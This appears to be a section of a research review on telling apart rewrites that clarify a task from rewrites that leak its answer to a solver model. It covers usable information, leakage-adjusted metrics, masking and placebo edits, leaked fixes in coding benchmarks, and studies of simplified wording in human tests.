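It might seem that information theory could settle the matter by counting how many bits about the answer the rewrite adds. In Claude Shannon's theory, the entropy H(A | X) is the uncertainty about the answer A that remains after reading the task X. The information that a rewrite R adds is the further drop in uncertainty:

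I(R; A | X) = H(A | X) − H(A | X, R).

The theory places no limit on how much the reader can compute. If the task determines its answer, such a reader has no uncertainty left after reading the task, so H(A | X) = 0. Reading the rewrite too cannot increase the uncertainty, so H(A | X, R) = 0 and the difference is zero. The original price item already determines that the first price was 50, so a rewrite that includes "the price was 50" adds no Shannon information, even if the helper copied the number from the answer key.

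All five rewrites of the price item score zero on this measure. Any lift they produce comes from sparing the solver some computation or the mistakes it would have made while doing it. Clarifying and solving are so hard to tell apart because both can spare the solver computation, whether the helper untangles a sentence or multiplies 0.8 by 1.2.

Some tasks do not contain enough information to determine their answer. Whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month depends on what "even" refers to, and a rewrite can add missing information about which reading the answer key uses. The answer to a factual question also depends on facts about the world, and a rewrite may supply one that the solver never learned.

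### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) revises information theory to account for limits on the reader's computing power. Its main example is an encrypted message. The encrypted and plain text carry the same information to a reader with unlimited computing power, but the plain text is far more useful to anyone else.

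Their definition starts with a predictive family V, the set of prediction methods available to the reader, such as everything a certain neural network could learn to do. Each method f reads X and assigns a probability f[X](A) to the correct answer. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best available method:

H_V(A | X) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[X](A).

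Usable information, or V-information, is the drop in this uncertainty compared with an empty input ∅:

I_V(X → A) = H_V(A | ∅) − H_V(A | X).

If V contains every possible function, this measure is the same as Shannon's. With a smaller V, processing a text can increase its usable information, which Shannon's theory rules out. Decrypting a message does this, and so does a helper that rewrites a task. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test datasets, describes such processing as making existing information more usable without creating any.

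The amount that a rewrite adds to the original is

I_V(R → A | X) = H_V(A | X) − H_V(A | X, R).

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a version for single items. For a rewrite x′ of a task x with answer a, the corresponding gain is

gain = log₂ p(a | x, x′) − log₂ p(a | x).

To estimate how much of the answer a rewrite carries, a tester can train one reader with the rewrites and another without them, then compare the probabilities they assign to the correct answer on items neither has seen. If the rewrite lowers that probability, the gain is negative.

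These definitions are still in use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates them and recommends them for expressing different comparisons on a common scale, in bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a newer theory of what a limited observer can learn from data, and it also concludes that computation can create information. But that theory is deliberately not tied to any particular question. The older measure fits better here because someone testing rewrites has a specific answer in mind.

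Suppose the price item has four options, 40, 48, 50 and 60, and the solver considers them equally likely. One helper writes that the answer is neither 40 nor 60. Another only clarifies that the second change applies to the reduced price.

| | 40 | 48 | 50 | 60 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Two options ruled out | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
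| Wording clarified | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 1 bit |

Both helpers raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.25 to 0.5, so both gains are log₂ 0.5 − log₂ 0.25 = −1 + 2 = 1 bit. The probabilities of the wrong options differ in this example, but they don't have to. Undoing only the rise gives 40, and undoing only the cut gives 60. A solver that now understands the question might rule out both answers, and the last two rows would then be the same.

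The size of the gain also doesn't show whether a rewrite clarified the task or solved it. Stating the answer would give about 2 bits, but so would a clarification that let the solver work out 50 with confidence. The maximum gain depends only on how unsure the solver was at the start.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless use a measure of this kind to detect leakage when they train ReQueR. A judging model computes the perplexity of the reference answer, which for an answer of one token (a word or piece of a word) is simply 1 divided by its probability. The penalty applies when

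perplexity(a | x) / perplexity(a | x′) > threshold,

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, the perplexity falls from 4 to 2 for both helpers, so the ratio is 2 for both. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is the gain in bits per token of the answer. The penalty is therefore a limit on usable information, and it would treat the two helpers identically.

The penalty probably works better than this suggests, because the judging model has to predict the answer immediately after reading the question, without any working. It can easily repeat an answer stated in the question, but even a clearly worded ten-step problem is hard to solve that way. The 0.96 rewrite could avoid the penalty for the same reason, since the model would still have to divide 48 by 0.96.

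### Separating leaking from non-leaking explanations

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to control for leakage directly. Their reader, called a simulator, has to predict another model's output ŷ from the input x and that model's explanation e. The measure takes three steps:

1. The simulator sees only the explanation. If it predicts ŷ correctly, the explanation counts as leaking.
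2. Within each group, leaking and non-leaking, the researchers average the change in the simulator's correctness when the explanation is added to the input.
3. They average the two group results with equal weight.

In symbols, with c equal to 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one,

LAS₁ = average of c(x, e) − c(x) over leaking explanations,
LAS₀ = the same average over non-leaking explanations,
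LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2.

The equal weights matter because most human explanations leak, about 85 percent in CoS-E and 97 percent in e-SNLI. In e-SNLI, the 3 percent that don't leak therefore determine half the score.

The adjustment changed which explanations looked best. On commonsense questions, the simulator predicted 92.3 percent of outputs correctly with explanations that one model wrote after choosing its answer, and 90.1 percent with human explanations. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and the human ones 14.7. Three of the researchers also did the simulator's task themselves on 600 items. They agreed with T5 about leakage on 468 items and found a leak that T5 had missed on 87 of the other 132, so a weak reader can understate leakage.

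Hase and colleagues then trained models to write explanations that would do better on the measure. The reward rose with the simulator's confidence in ŷ given the input and the explanation, and fell with its confidence given the explanation alone:

reward = α p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) p(ŷ | e).

For the model that had scored −1.3, penalising leakage with a gradient-based version of this training reduced the share of explanations that gave the output away from 85.6 to 75.2 percent and raised the adjusted score to 3.1. That rise was not statistically significant, and only one of the method's four score changes was. A reinforcement learning version was unstable and left the same model at −9.2.

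The measure doesn't work if a tester applies it unchanged to rewrites. In the earlier example of 100 items, the solver got 50 right in both wordings, gained 16, lost 4 and got 30 wrong in both. It gets 66 right from the rewrite alone, so all 66 count as leaking. If also seeing the original doesn't change its answers, LAS₁ is 16/66, or 0.24, LAS₀ is −4/34, or −0.12, and the final score is 0.06. This score is the lift with gains and losses weighted differently. The tester would have to get the leakage label from one of the restricted readers described above, such as one that answers without any working.

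### Comparing with an empty restatement

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, use a different baseline. For each question and answer they construct a vacuous rationale b, which joins the two into a statement and explains nothing. An example is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score of a real rationale r for the answer y is what it adds to that statement:

REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b).

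On ECQA, rationale quality and LAS scored the vacuous statements high, while REV scored them low. All three measures ranked the human rationales first.

A rewrite needs a different baseline, because b already contains the answer and a rewrite could add almost nothing to it. The natural choice is a plain paraphrase that doesn't solve any of the task. Zhang and colleagues included free paraphrases in their controls for a similar reason. The baseline should also be about as long as the rewrite. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.895 between the usable information in rationales and their average length. That correlation is across only seven datasets with very different tasks, so length may not be the cause, but matching it is easy.

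### Removing the leak before measuring

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to measure only the part of a rationale that does not leak. If r_L is the leaking part, they want

I_V(r without r_L → y | x).

A small model first learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and the words it relies on most across the dataset count as suspected leaks. Another model then writes a version of the rationale for each possible answer, changing those words to suit it. The reader trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that helps predict the answer in some versions but not in others. The score is how much higher this reader's log-probability for the correct answer is than that of a reader without the rationale.

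The tests used yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the human-written rationale for it gives facts such as "people can ride horses." A good measure should score that rationale about the same with or without the sentence "The answer is True" at the end, and should give low scores to a rationale that is only a restatement or only the answer.

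| Measure | Human facts | Facts plus answer | Restatement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable information, uncorrected | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| Rationale quality | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only RORA passes. Uncorrected usable information gives the bare answer a score of 0.673, close to the 0.69 nats of information in a full answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. LAS is undefined when every rationale leaks, because the non-leaking group is empty and the formula divides by zero. RORA also matched human ratings of individual rationales better than REV did, though its correlation was still modest (0.36, against 0.05 for REV).

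The leaks in this test were crude, and RORA would miss some of the other ways a rewrite can leak. Its first stage looks for words that give answers away across the whole dataset, such as "True", but the number 0.96 gives something away in only one item. Its second stage needs a list of possible answers, so it suits multiple-choice tests but not open arithmetic problems. RORA could therefore catch a helper that hints at the right option in a recurring phrase, but probably not one that does a calculation.

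### What newer studies have corrected

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid the problem by changing what the reader has to predict. The reader sees a model's answer to one case, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and must predict its answer for a similar patient. It does this with and without the model's explanation. An explanation that only restates the first answer is worthless here, because the reader has that answer in both conditions. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

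normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Explanations produced 11.0 to 36.5 percent of the possible improvement across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, averaged over five readers.

The equivalent test for rewrites would show the solver one item with its rewrite and answer, then score the solver on a different item that tests the same skill at the same difficulty. In the baseline, the solver would see the first item and its answer without the rewrite. A gain over the baseline could not come from copying the first answer. But the lack of a gain would prove little, because clarifying an awkward sentence in the first item doesn't help with an item that doesn't contain that sentence.

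Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that models used as readers may hardly need explanations to predict the outputs of a text classifier, a model that sorts texts into classes. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a reader that always gave the true class would score 0.5. Without any examples or explanations, readers scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. The quality of the explanations made little difference. To explain the class "dentist", one method gave words that count in its favour, like "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another gave only words that count against it, like "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both methods averaged 0.712 on a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons.

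Earlier work replaced the class names with codes such as Class_0 to stop readers from solving the task. Poché and colleagues show that this rewards leakage. They added a fake method whose explanations only revealed which class each code stood for, and it scored higher than every real method. They recommend including such a baseline in any test with hidden labels. Testers of rewrites could do the same by scoring a rewrite that only gives the answer, such as "the price was 50". If it scores highest, a high score for another rewrite is not evidence of clarity.

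### The choice of reader

All these measures except string search and judging depend on the reader. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that different models' scores for single items correlated above 0.80 on one dataset, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on another. When Jiang and colleagues replaced T5 with DeBERTa as the reader, the RORA score of the human facts rose from 0.115 to 0.381. In the experiments of Poché and colleagues, three readers gained slightly from explanations, while the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with them.

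Rankings can be more stable than scores. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models growing portions of the reasoning of 12 stronger ones and recorded how often they reached the right answer. The two readers' rankings of the 12 correlated at 0.90. The most accurate of the stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh, so being good at a task does not make a model's reasoning useful to a weaker reader. Using only portions from before the correct answer first appeared gave a similar ranking, with an average correlation of 0.84. Those portions could still contain intermediate results. (The position of the answer can also serve as a measure in its own right, as in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026).)

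A tester can also make use of the dependence on the reader. Suppose four readers attempt the price item with its four options. The first can do nothing with percentages and can't divide, so it guesses. The second can divide but can't combine two percentages, and guesses as well. The third has both skills but assumes that the changes cancel, and gives 50 a probability of only 0.10. The fourth gives it 0.95. If each rewrite helps exactly those readers that lack what it supplies, the gains in bits might look like this:

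| Reader | List of quantities | The 0.96 rewrite | The answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot use percentages or divide | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Can divide but not combine percentages | 0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Has both skills but misreads the item | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Nearly always right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second reader is the most useful for telling fair rewrites from unfair ones, because it can't do the step that the 0.96 rewrite does for it, and clearer wording can't make up for that. The first reader detects only a rewrite that states the answer. The third is the kind of solver a helper is meant to help, but it gains about as much from the fair rewrite as from the unfair ones. The fourth has almost nothing to gain from any rewrite.

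Few real models lack only one skill. The closest substitute may be a capable model that has to answer without writing out any steps. Cheng and colleagues found that such models were better at setting up an expression than at calculating its value, so if a rewrite greatly improved their answers, that would suggest the helper had done some of the calculation.

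## Removing or inserting the answer and running the solver again

A rewrite can contain the answer without the solver relying on it. If a helper adds "the price was 50" to the price item, a strong solver will answer 50, as it would have without the addition. String searches and judges can detect the answer in the text, but not whether it changed the solver's result.

Li and colleagues found that solvers scored about 30 points higher on condensed documents that contained the answer than on documents of equal length that didn't. Some of that difference may come from the questions, because helpers and solvers both do better on easy ones. To rule this out, a tester has to take one rewrite, change only whether the answer appears in it, and run the solver again.

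### Four edits to the same rewrite

Li and colleagues used edits of this kind in their main experiment. Their helpers see the question while condensing the retrieved passages, and the solver answers from the condensed text alone. The questions come from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two datasets where most questions require combining facts from several documents.

The solvers came from three model families (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-35B and GLM-4.7). The helper was either a model related to the solver, or DeepSeek-V3, or the related model with DeepSeek-V3 checking its text. Each of the four pairings of solver and dataset was tested with all three helper arrangements, giving twelve runs of 1,000 questions.

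| Edit | Change to the rewrite | Rewrites it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Every occurrence of the answer becomes a mask token (the word MASK in square brackets) | Those with the answer |
| Placebo | A random stretch of other text, with as many words as the answer, becomes the same token | Those with the answer |
| Insert at the start | "Note:" and the answer go before the text | Those without it |
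| Insert in the middle | The answer goes between two sentences near the midpoint | Those without it |

The placebo edit is there because any hole in a text can confuse a solver. Subtracting its effect leaves the effect of losing the answer itself, which Li and colleagues call the causal estimate:

causal estimate = change after removal − change after placebo.

The score is F1, which measures the overlap in words between the solver's answer and the reference. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the solver's words that are in the reference and the share of the reference's words that are in the solver's answer. If the reference is "Ridley Scott" and the solver writes "It was Ridley Scott", the shares are 0.5 and 1, and F1 is 0.67, or 67 points.

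In one run, Qwen2.5-7B answered HotpotQA questions from text condensed by the larger Qwen2.5-72B. For 598 questions, both the raw passages and the condensed text contained the answer. Removing it lowered F1 by 40.7 points and the placebo edit lowered it by 12.5, so the causal estimate is

−40.7 − (−12.5) = −28.2 points,

with a 95 percent confidence interval from −31.1 to −25.3. This was the smallest effect of the twelve. The largest was 64.1 points.

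The placebo figures are less reliable than the rest. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the placebo edit lowered the same solver's score by 12.6 points in the main analysis (808 questions) and by 1.9 points in a companion analysis (829 questions), a gap too large for the 21 extra questions to explain. Removing a random stretch of text is also a mild placebo, since the stretch will often contain nothing the solver needs. Removing a different name or date would be a stricter comparison. Even so, removing the answer lowered scores by at least 37 points in every run, and the placebo never lowered them by more than 13, so these solvers clearly relied on the answer.

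Insertion gave weaker results. Putting the answer at the start raised F1 by 0.7 to 9.7 points in ten of the twelve runs, while putting it in the middle lowered F1 in nine. Li and colleagues conclude that the answer's position matters. Question type probably matters too. In the masking data for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, 252 of the 363 rewrites that lacked the answer string were for yes-or-no questions, and inserting "Note: yes." doesn't make clear what the "yes" refers to. Insertion also had no placebo, such as a wrong answer in the same place.

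### The choice of mask

An older method uses no placebo. The tester masks the answer in the rewrite and compares the solver's score with its score on the raw passages. If the masked rewrite still does better, the remaining gain seems to come from something other than the answer. Li and colleagues tried this with five different replacements for the answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 2WikiMultihopQA:

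| What the solver read | F1 | Difference from raw passages |
|---|---|---|
| Raw passages | 17.5 | |
| Condensed text | 62.2 | +44.6 |
| Answer replaced by the usual mask token | 21.6 | +4.1 |
| Answer replaced by a row of symbols | 14.2 | −3.3 |
| Answer replaced by the word REMOVED in brackets | 13.2 | −4.3 |
| Answer replaced by "the answer was removed" | 11.2 | −6.4 |
| Answer replaced by "thing" | 9.7 | −7.8 |

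A tester using the usual token would report that the helper contributed 4.12 points beyond the answer, but using any of the others would show a loss. On HotpotQA, all five replacements gave a loss, from 4.0 to 9.1 points. The usual token may do better because models have often seen it used as a blank to fill in, so the solver guesses, whereas "thing" only makes the sentence strange.

This problem affects the causal estimate less. Removal and placebo use the same token, so any general effect of the token cancels in the subtraction. But an effect that depends on the token's position doesn't cancel, and a blank in place of an answer may well prompt more guessing than a blank elsewhere.

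The comparison with raw passages has a more basic flaw, whichever token the tester picks, because the raw passages still contain the answer that was masked in the rewrite. A solver can therefore do worse on the masked rewrite even if the helper organised the evidence well. A fair test would mask the answer in both texts and compare the scores, but Li and colleagues edited only the rewrites.

### Needing the answer and being handed it

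Li and colleagues' own data make it hard to accept their conclusion that most of the improvement can't be attributed to better selection and organisation of the evidence.

The main difficulty is that the raw passages usually contained the answer already. Of the 829 questions on 2WikiMultihopQA whose rewrites contained the answer, at least 808 also had it in the raw passages. Even if scores on the other 21 had all risen from 0 to 100, they would account for only 2.5 points of the 44.6-point lift. Nearly all of the lift therefore came from questions where the answer was present both before and after rewriting, so its presence can't explain the improvement.

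The helper had picked the answer out of several pages and put it beside the facts that connect it to the question. Removing the answer undoes that work, so the solver can fail even if the helper was useful, just as a reader would fail if a librarian opened a book to the right page and someone then blacked out the key sentence.

The size of the removal effect also doesn't track the lift. With the related model as helper, the four pairings came out like this:

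| Solver and dataset | Lift (F1 points) | Causal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | +38.7 | −32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | +27.2 | −28.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, HotpotQA | +7.8 | −41.0 |
| GLM-4.7, HotpotQA | −1.6 | −64.1 |

GLM-4.7 relied on the answer most but gained nothing from the helper. It scored 73.7 on the raw passages, so it could evidently find the answer there. When it was given only the condensed text, it needed the answer to be in that text, as any reader would. The causal estimate measures how much a solver's score drops when its only source of the answer is removed, not a share of the lift. A solver with a high score can lose more points.

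Other experiments by Li and colleagues are consistent with the helper contributing by finding the answer. When they hid the question from the Qwen2.5-72B helper, the share of its HotpotQA rewrites that contained the answer fell from 79 to 50 percent, although the rewrites became almost four times as long. Among Qwen2.5 solvers of different sizes, the gain from rewriting on HotpotQA was about 20 points for the smallest and 1 point for the largest.

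The lift depends a lot on the set-up. With a larger sample and different settings, Qwen2.5-7B had an F1 score of 65 instead of 23 on raw HotpotQA passages, and condensing them added only about 10 points. F1 penalises long answers, so a solver can score 23 even when its answers are correct. Some of the larger lift may just reflect shorter answers.

Removing the answer from a rewrite shows that the solver needed it, but whether the helper should have found it depends on what the score is meant to measure. In a product that answers questions from documents, finding the answer is the helper's job. But if a developer reports the score as the small solver's ability to read long documents, the helper has done the part that the test was supposed to measure. A fifth of the Qwen2.5-72B rewrites on HotpotQA contained the answer and had fewer than 50 tokens, which leaves the solver little to read.

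Masking misses reworded answers, so Li and colleagues searched the 829 masked 2WikiMultihopQA texts for shortened forms of the answer, such as "Scott" for "Ridley Scott". They found matches in 96 texts, though some were false alarms ("heart" for "Heart attack"). Leaving out all 96 raised the difference from raw passages from 4.1 to 5.2 points, so the shortened forms didn't cause it.

### Rewriting from background without the answer

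A tester can also try to keep the answer out of the helper's material from the start. Majurski and Matuszek (2026), in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, did this for questions that come with a background text. The experiment had four steps:

1. A model deleted from the background whatever gave away the answer, leaving what they call answer-free context.
2. A helper used this context to rewrite the question, spelling out assumptions and adding background.
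3. A judging model compared the rewrite with the original. It discarded rewrites that had drifted from the original question or that gave away more of the answer.
4. Solvers answered the rewritten question without seeing the context.

In tests of 19 solvers on 11 public datasets and several sets of newly generated questions, the rewrites raised accuracy by 13.0 points on average. In the best-known result, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 13.9 to 37.2 percent on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions.

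Majurski and Matuszek also tested whether the solver could do without a separate rewriting step. Placing the context before the original question didn't help consistently, and the rewritten question alone scored 13.5 points higher on average than the original question with context. When the solver rewrote the question and answered it in a single response, the gain disappeared. They conclude that rewriting and answering have to be separate steps.

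This is weaker evidence for clarification than it looks, because the helper's prompt included the correct answer. Only the background did not contain it. The prompt forbade the helper from giving the answer away, and the judge was meant to enforce this, but a helper that has seen the answer can point toward it without stating it.

In their own example, the helper changes a question about what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals into one about which portion of the electromagnetic spectrum those lasers operate in. "What kind" could also have referred to the laser's design or purpose, and nothing in the answer-free context points to the spectrum, so the helper most likely got the idea from the answer. The rewrite removes an ambiguity, but a helper working for a real user would have had to guess which meaning was intended.

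The answer in the prompt also weakens the evidence that rewriting has to be a separate step. A solver that rewrites and answers in one response can't be given the answer, or there would be nothing to test. So the one-step and two-step versions probably also differed in what the rewriting model knew. They differed in which model did the rewriting too, since the separate helpers were fixed and some of the solvers were much smaller.

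On Humanity's Last Exam and the generated questions, solvers on the whole scored no higher with the rewrites than with the original question preceded by the context. The rise from 13.9 to 37.2 percent may therefore be due more to the added background than to clearer wording. Majurski and Matuszek suggest that these sets may differ from the rest because their questions need more reasoning, or because they are the only ones published after all the solvers' training data ended, so the solvers can't have memorized them.

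The next experiment would be to run the same helper on the same context, once with the answer in its prompt and once without. Any gain that remained without the answer could not have come from the reference answer, though a capable helper might still have worked the answer out itself.

### Editing a step in mathematics

In mathematics, the leak may be an intermediate result, such as the 0.96 in the price item, so the tester has to mark every result in the rewrite that the original doesn't state. Masking 0.96 alone would make the item unsolvable, because the rewrite has dropped the two 20 percent figures. A fair removal replaces the result with the facts it follows from, here the 20 percent cut and the 20 percent rise. As a placebo, the tester would restore the original wording of another part of the rewrite of about the same length.

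Removing one step at a time is likely to understate how much the solver relies on a longer rewrite. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or altering a single step of a model's reasoning rarely matters, because the model can recover the answer from the other steps. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that on problems four models had solved, they could cut an average of 61 to 93 percent of the steps from the end of the reasoning and still get the right answer. A tester should therefore remove all the derived results together, then restore them one by one to see which matter.

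Another option, which needs no mask, is to swap the result for a wrong one that leads to a known answer. Suppose the solver sees the original price item along with a note that the two changes multiply the price by 0.75. A solver that uses the note will divide 48 by 0.75 and answer 64, while one that does its own multiplication will answer 50. No common mistake on this item leads to 64, so the answer shows whether the solver used the note.

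*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) reports a test of this kind on chains of two to six lookups among made-up names. When the researchers replaced a name in Qwen3-4B's reasoning, the model switched to the predicted answer 88.2 percent of the time. When they instead changed the model's internal activations at that step and left the text alone, it switched 76.9 percent of the time. They take this as a sign that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its own reasoning. This matters less for rewrites, because a solver receives only text from a helper.

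Solvers often ignore a swapped value when they can also see the original task. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) had models trace a short program line by line and predict its output, then changed the value of one variable in the trace. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an output that matched its own trace 74 percent of the time, but matched the edited trace only 17 percent of the time. It could work out the result from the program itself. A solver that rejects a wrong value might still save effort by accepting a correct one, so a failed swap doesn't prove that the step was useless. A successful swap can also mislead, because models across the paper's four tasks tended to follow edits that introduced a mistake more readily than edits that corrected one.

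Insertion is easier to adapt, because the tester can vary how much to insert. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models worked solutions with random words hidden and found that accuracy rose smoothly with the share they revealed. Showing only the beginning of a solution made little difference until most of it was visible, even though they had reworded the solutions to leave out the final answer.

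Giving a solver the answer to a late step seems to help more than giving it the answer to an early one. *H²R* (2026) describes problems with three linked questions, where models had to answer the last. Giving them the first answer raised accuracy by 5.5 points on average, and giving them the second raised it by 8.0.

A tester could compare the effect of a helper's rewrites with such a curve. Suppose the rewrites raise the solver's accuracy by 12 points, the same gain as showing it 60 percent of a worked solution. It would be surprising if clearer wording alone helped that much, so the tester would have good reason to read the rewrites closely, although the match wouldn't prove leakage.

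### Editing a suggested fix in code

Programming benchmarks built from real bug reports have the same problem even without a helper, because people who report bugs sometimes suggest the fix. *Agentless* (2024) found the exact patch in 4.3 percent of the reports in SWE-bench Lite, a widely used benchmark of this kind. Another 9.7 percent described the exact steps toward the patch in words, which a search for the patch itself would miss. A further 5.0 percent proposed a different fix from the developers', which can mislead a solver as the swap edit does.

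Counting leaks can exaggerate their effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit of one agent that had solved 12.47 percent of its tasks. About a third of those successes involved a leaked solution, and nearly another third had passed only weak tests. Excluding both groups lowered the rate to 3.97 percent. The lower figure assumes that the agent needed the leaked solution every time, though it might have fixed some of those bugs without it.

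In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) measured reliance by deleting one kind of information at a time from 65 detailed bug reports and running an agent with three different models on every version. Two of the researchers repaired any sentence that a deletion had broken instead of leaving a mask, which avoids the mask-token problem.

Their results are odds ratios, where 1 means no change in the odds of a successful fix. For a bug that the agent fixes 70 percent of the time with the full report, the ratios translate as follows:

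| Information deleted | Odds ratio | Success rate, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the bug | 1.15 | 73% |
| Observed behaviour | 0.87 | 67% |
| Steps to reproduce and expected behaviour | 0.82 | 66% |
| Location of the bug | 0.78 | 65% |
| Suggested fix | 0.65 | 60% |
| Location and suggested fix | 0.42 | 49% |

Deleting the suggested fix was the only single deletion that had a statistically significant effect. The other deletions can serve as rough placebos, and the effect is modest compared with theirs. It is about 6 points larger than the effect of deleting the steps to reproduce, and the uncertainty ranges of those two results overlap widely. Deleting both the suggested fix and the location reduced the agent's success far more, probably because either hint can partly make up for the loss of the other. In this example, the agent would still fix about half of the bugs with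 neither hint, so it would be wrong to discount every success on a report that contained them.

In some benchmarks, the agent can find the answer in the program files it works on, because they can include later versions that contain the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Blocking a leak shouldn't help a model, so the 15 new passes give an idea of how many results change by chance, much as a placebo edit would.

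To test an AI that rewrites bug reports, a tester could label each sentence it adds as a symptom, a location or a fix, then delete one kind at a time, rerun the solver, and run the project's tests on the resulting patches. Whether the rewrite should include suggested fixes is a separate question. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that leaving such hints in a benchmark may be valid if the reports an agent will receive in practice are equally explicit.

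## Who gains from simpler wording in human tests

Test makers faced a version of this problem long before language models. A pupil who is still learning English may miss a mathematics question because of one unfamiliar word, so test makers reword the question. If the pupil then answers correctly, the new wording may have removed a reading difficulty or made the mathematics easier. The masking and insertion experiments address this ambiguity by changing the rewrite, while educational researchers mostly keep the rewrite the same and compare how much it helps different readers.

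### Difficulty that doesn't belong to the test

A test item has construct-irrelevant difficulty if something other than the ability it is meant to measure makes it harder for some people. *Linguistic Complexity, Schematic Representations, and Differential Item Functioning for English Language Learners* (Martiniello, 2009) applied this idea, which came from the psychologist Samuel Messick, to a state mathematics test for fourth-graders. It compared English learners (pupils not yet fluent in English) with other pupils who were equally good at mathematics. The more complicated an item's everyday language, the harder the item was for English learners relative to the other pupils. Diagrams and similar aids weakened the effect.

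Martiniello left mathematical terms out of the measure of complexity because understanding them is part of what a mathematics test measures. Similarly, in the price item, a helper can fairly replace "shop" with a more familiar word, but explaining what "20 percent" means would do part of the task if the item tests reasoning with percentages. Training slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2025), include a similar warning that efforts to make a test accessible can make it easier in inappropriate ways.

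### The interaction hypothesis

If a rewording only removes a reading difficulty, it should help the pupils who have that difficulty and do nothing for the rest, who already understood the original. Researchers call this prediction the interaction hypothesis. If the rewording makes the mathematics easier, fluent readers should gain too, because they also get some items wrong.

To test this, researchers give the original items to some pupils in each group and the reworded items to others, which produces four average scores. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) describes this design and the research that had used it. For that report, the council, a US scientific advisory body, commissioned a review of the research from Sireci, Li and Scarpati, in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*. They suggested a weaker standard, under which everyone may gain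 as long as the pupils with the difficulty gain more. This larger gain is called differential boost:

differential boost = (R₁ − O₁) − (R₀ − O₀),

where O is the average score on the original items, R is the average on the reworded ones, and the subscripts mark pupils with the reading difficulty (1) and without it (0). The strict hypothesis requires the first gain to be positive and the second to be about zero. The weaker standard only requires the difference to be positive.

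English learners can gain more than native speakers from simpler wording even when it barely helps them. In a 2001 experiment by Abedi, Hofstetter and others, simplified wording narrowed the gap between the two groups. Sireci and colleagues pointed out that this happened because the native speakers did worse on the simplified items, while the learners did not do much better. Anyone who measures the difference between the two groups' gains should therefore report each gain as well.

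### Experiments with reworded items

The early results were weak. Abedi and Lord (2001) tested simplified mathematics items with 1,174 pupils. The National Research Council lists the gains as small and not statistically significant, with no interaction (no sign that English learners gained more than other pupils). Six of the experiments in the council's review tested simplified wording with English learners. Only one found that it helped them more than other pupils, as predicted, and only in eighth grade.

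The most informative experiment came later, in *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students* (Sato, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2010). The researchers rewrote 25 multiple-choice mathematics items in simpler language. Within each class, they randomly assigned the original set to about half the pupils and the reworded set to the rest. They analyzed results from 4,617 seventh- and eighth-graders in California, divided into three groups. Pupils in the middle group were not learning English as a new language but had scored below the state's standard in English.

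| Group | Pupils | Original items (correct out of 25) | Reworded items | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 1,214 | 8.40 | 9.16 | 0.76 |
| Other pupils, weak in English | 1,625 | 10.23 | 10.69 | 0.46 |
| Other pupils, proficient in English | 1,778 | 15.59 | 15.63 | 0.04 |

The gain shrinks as reading ability rises and almost disappears among the proficient readers, as the interaction hypothesis predicts. Those readers had missed more than a third of the original items, so they had plenty of room to improve if the rewording had made the mathematics easier.

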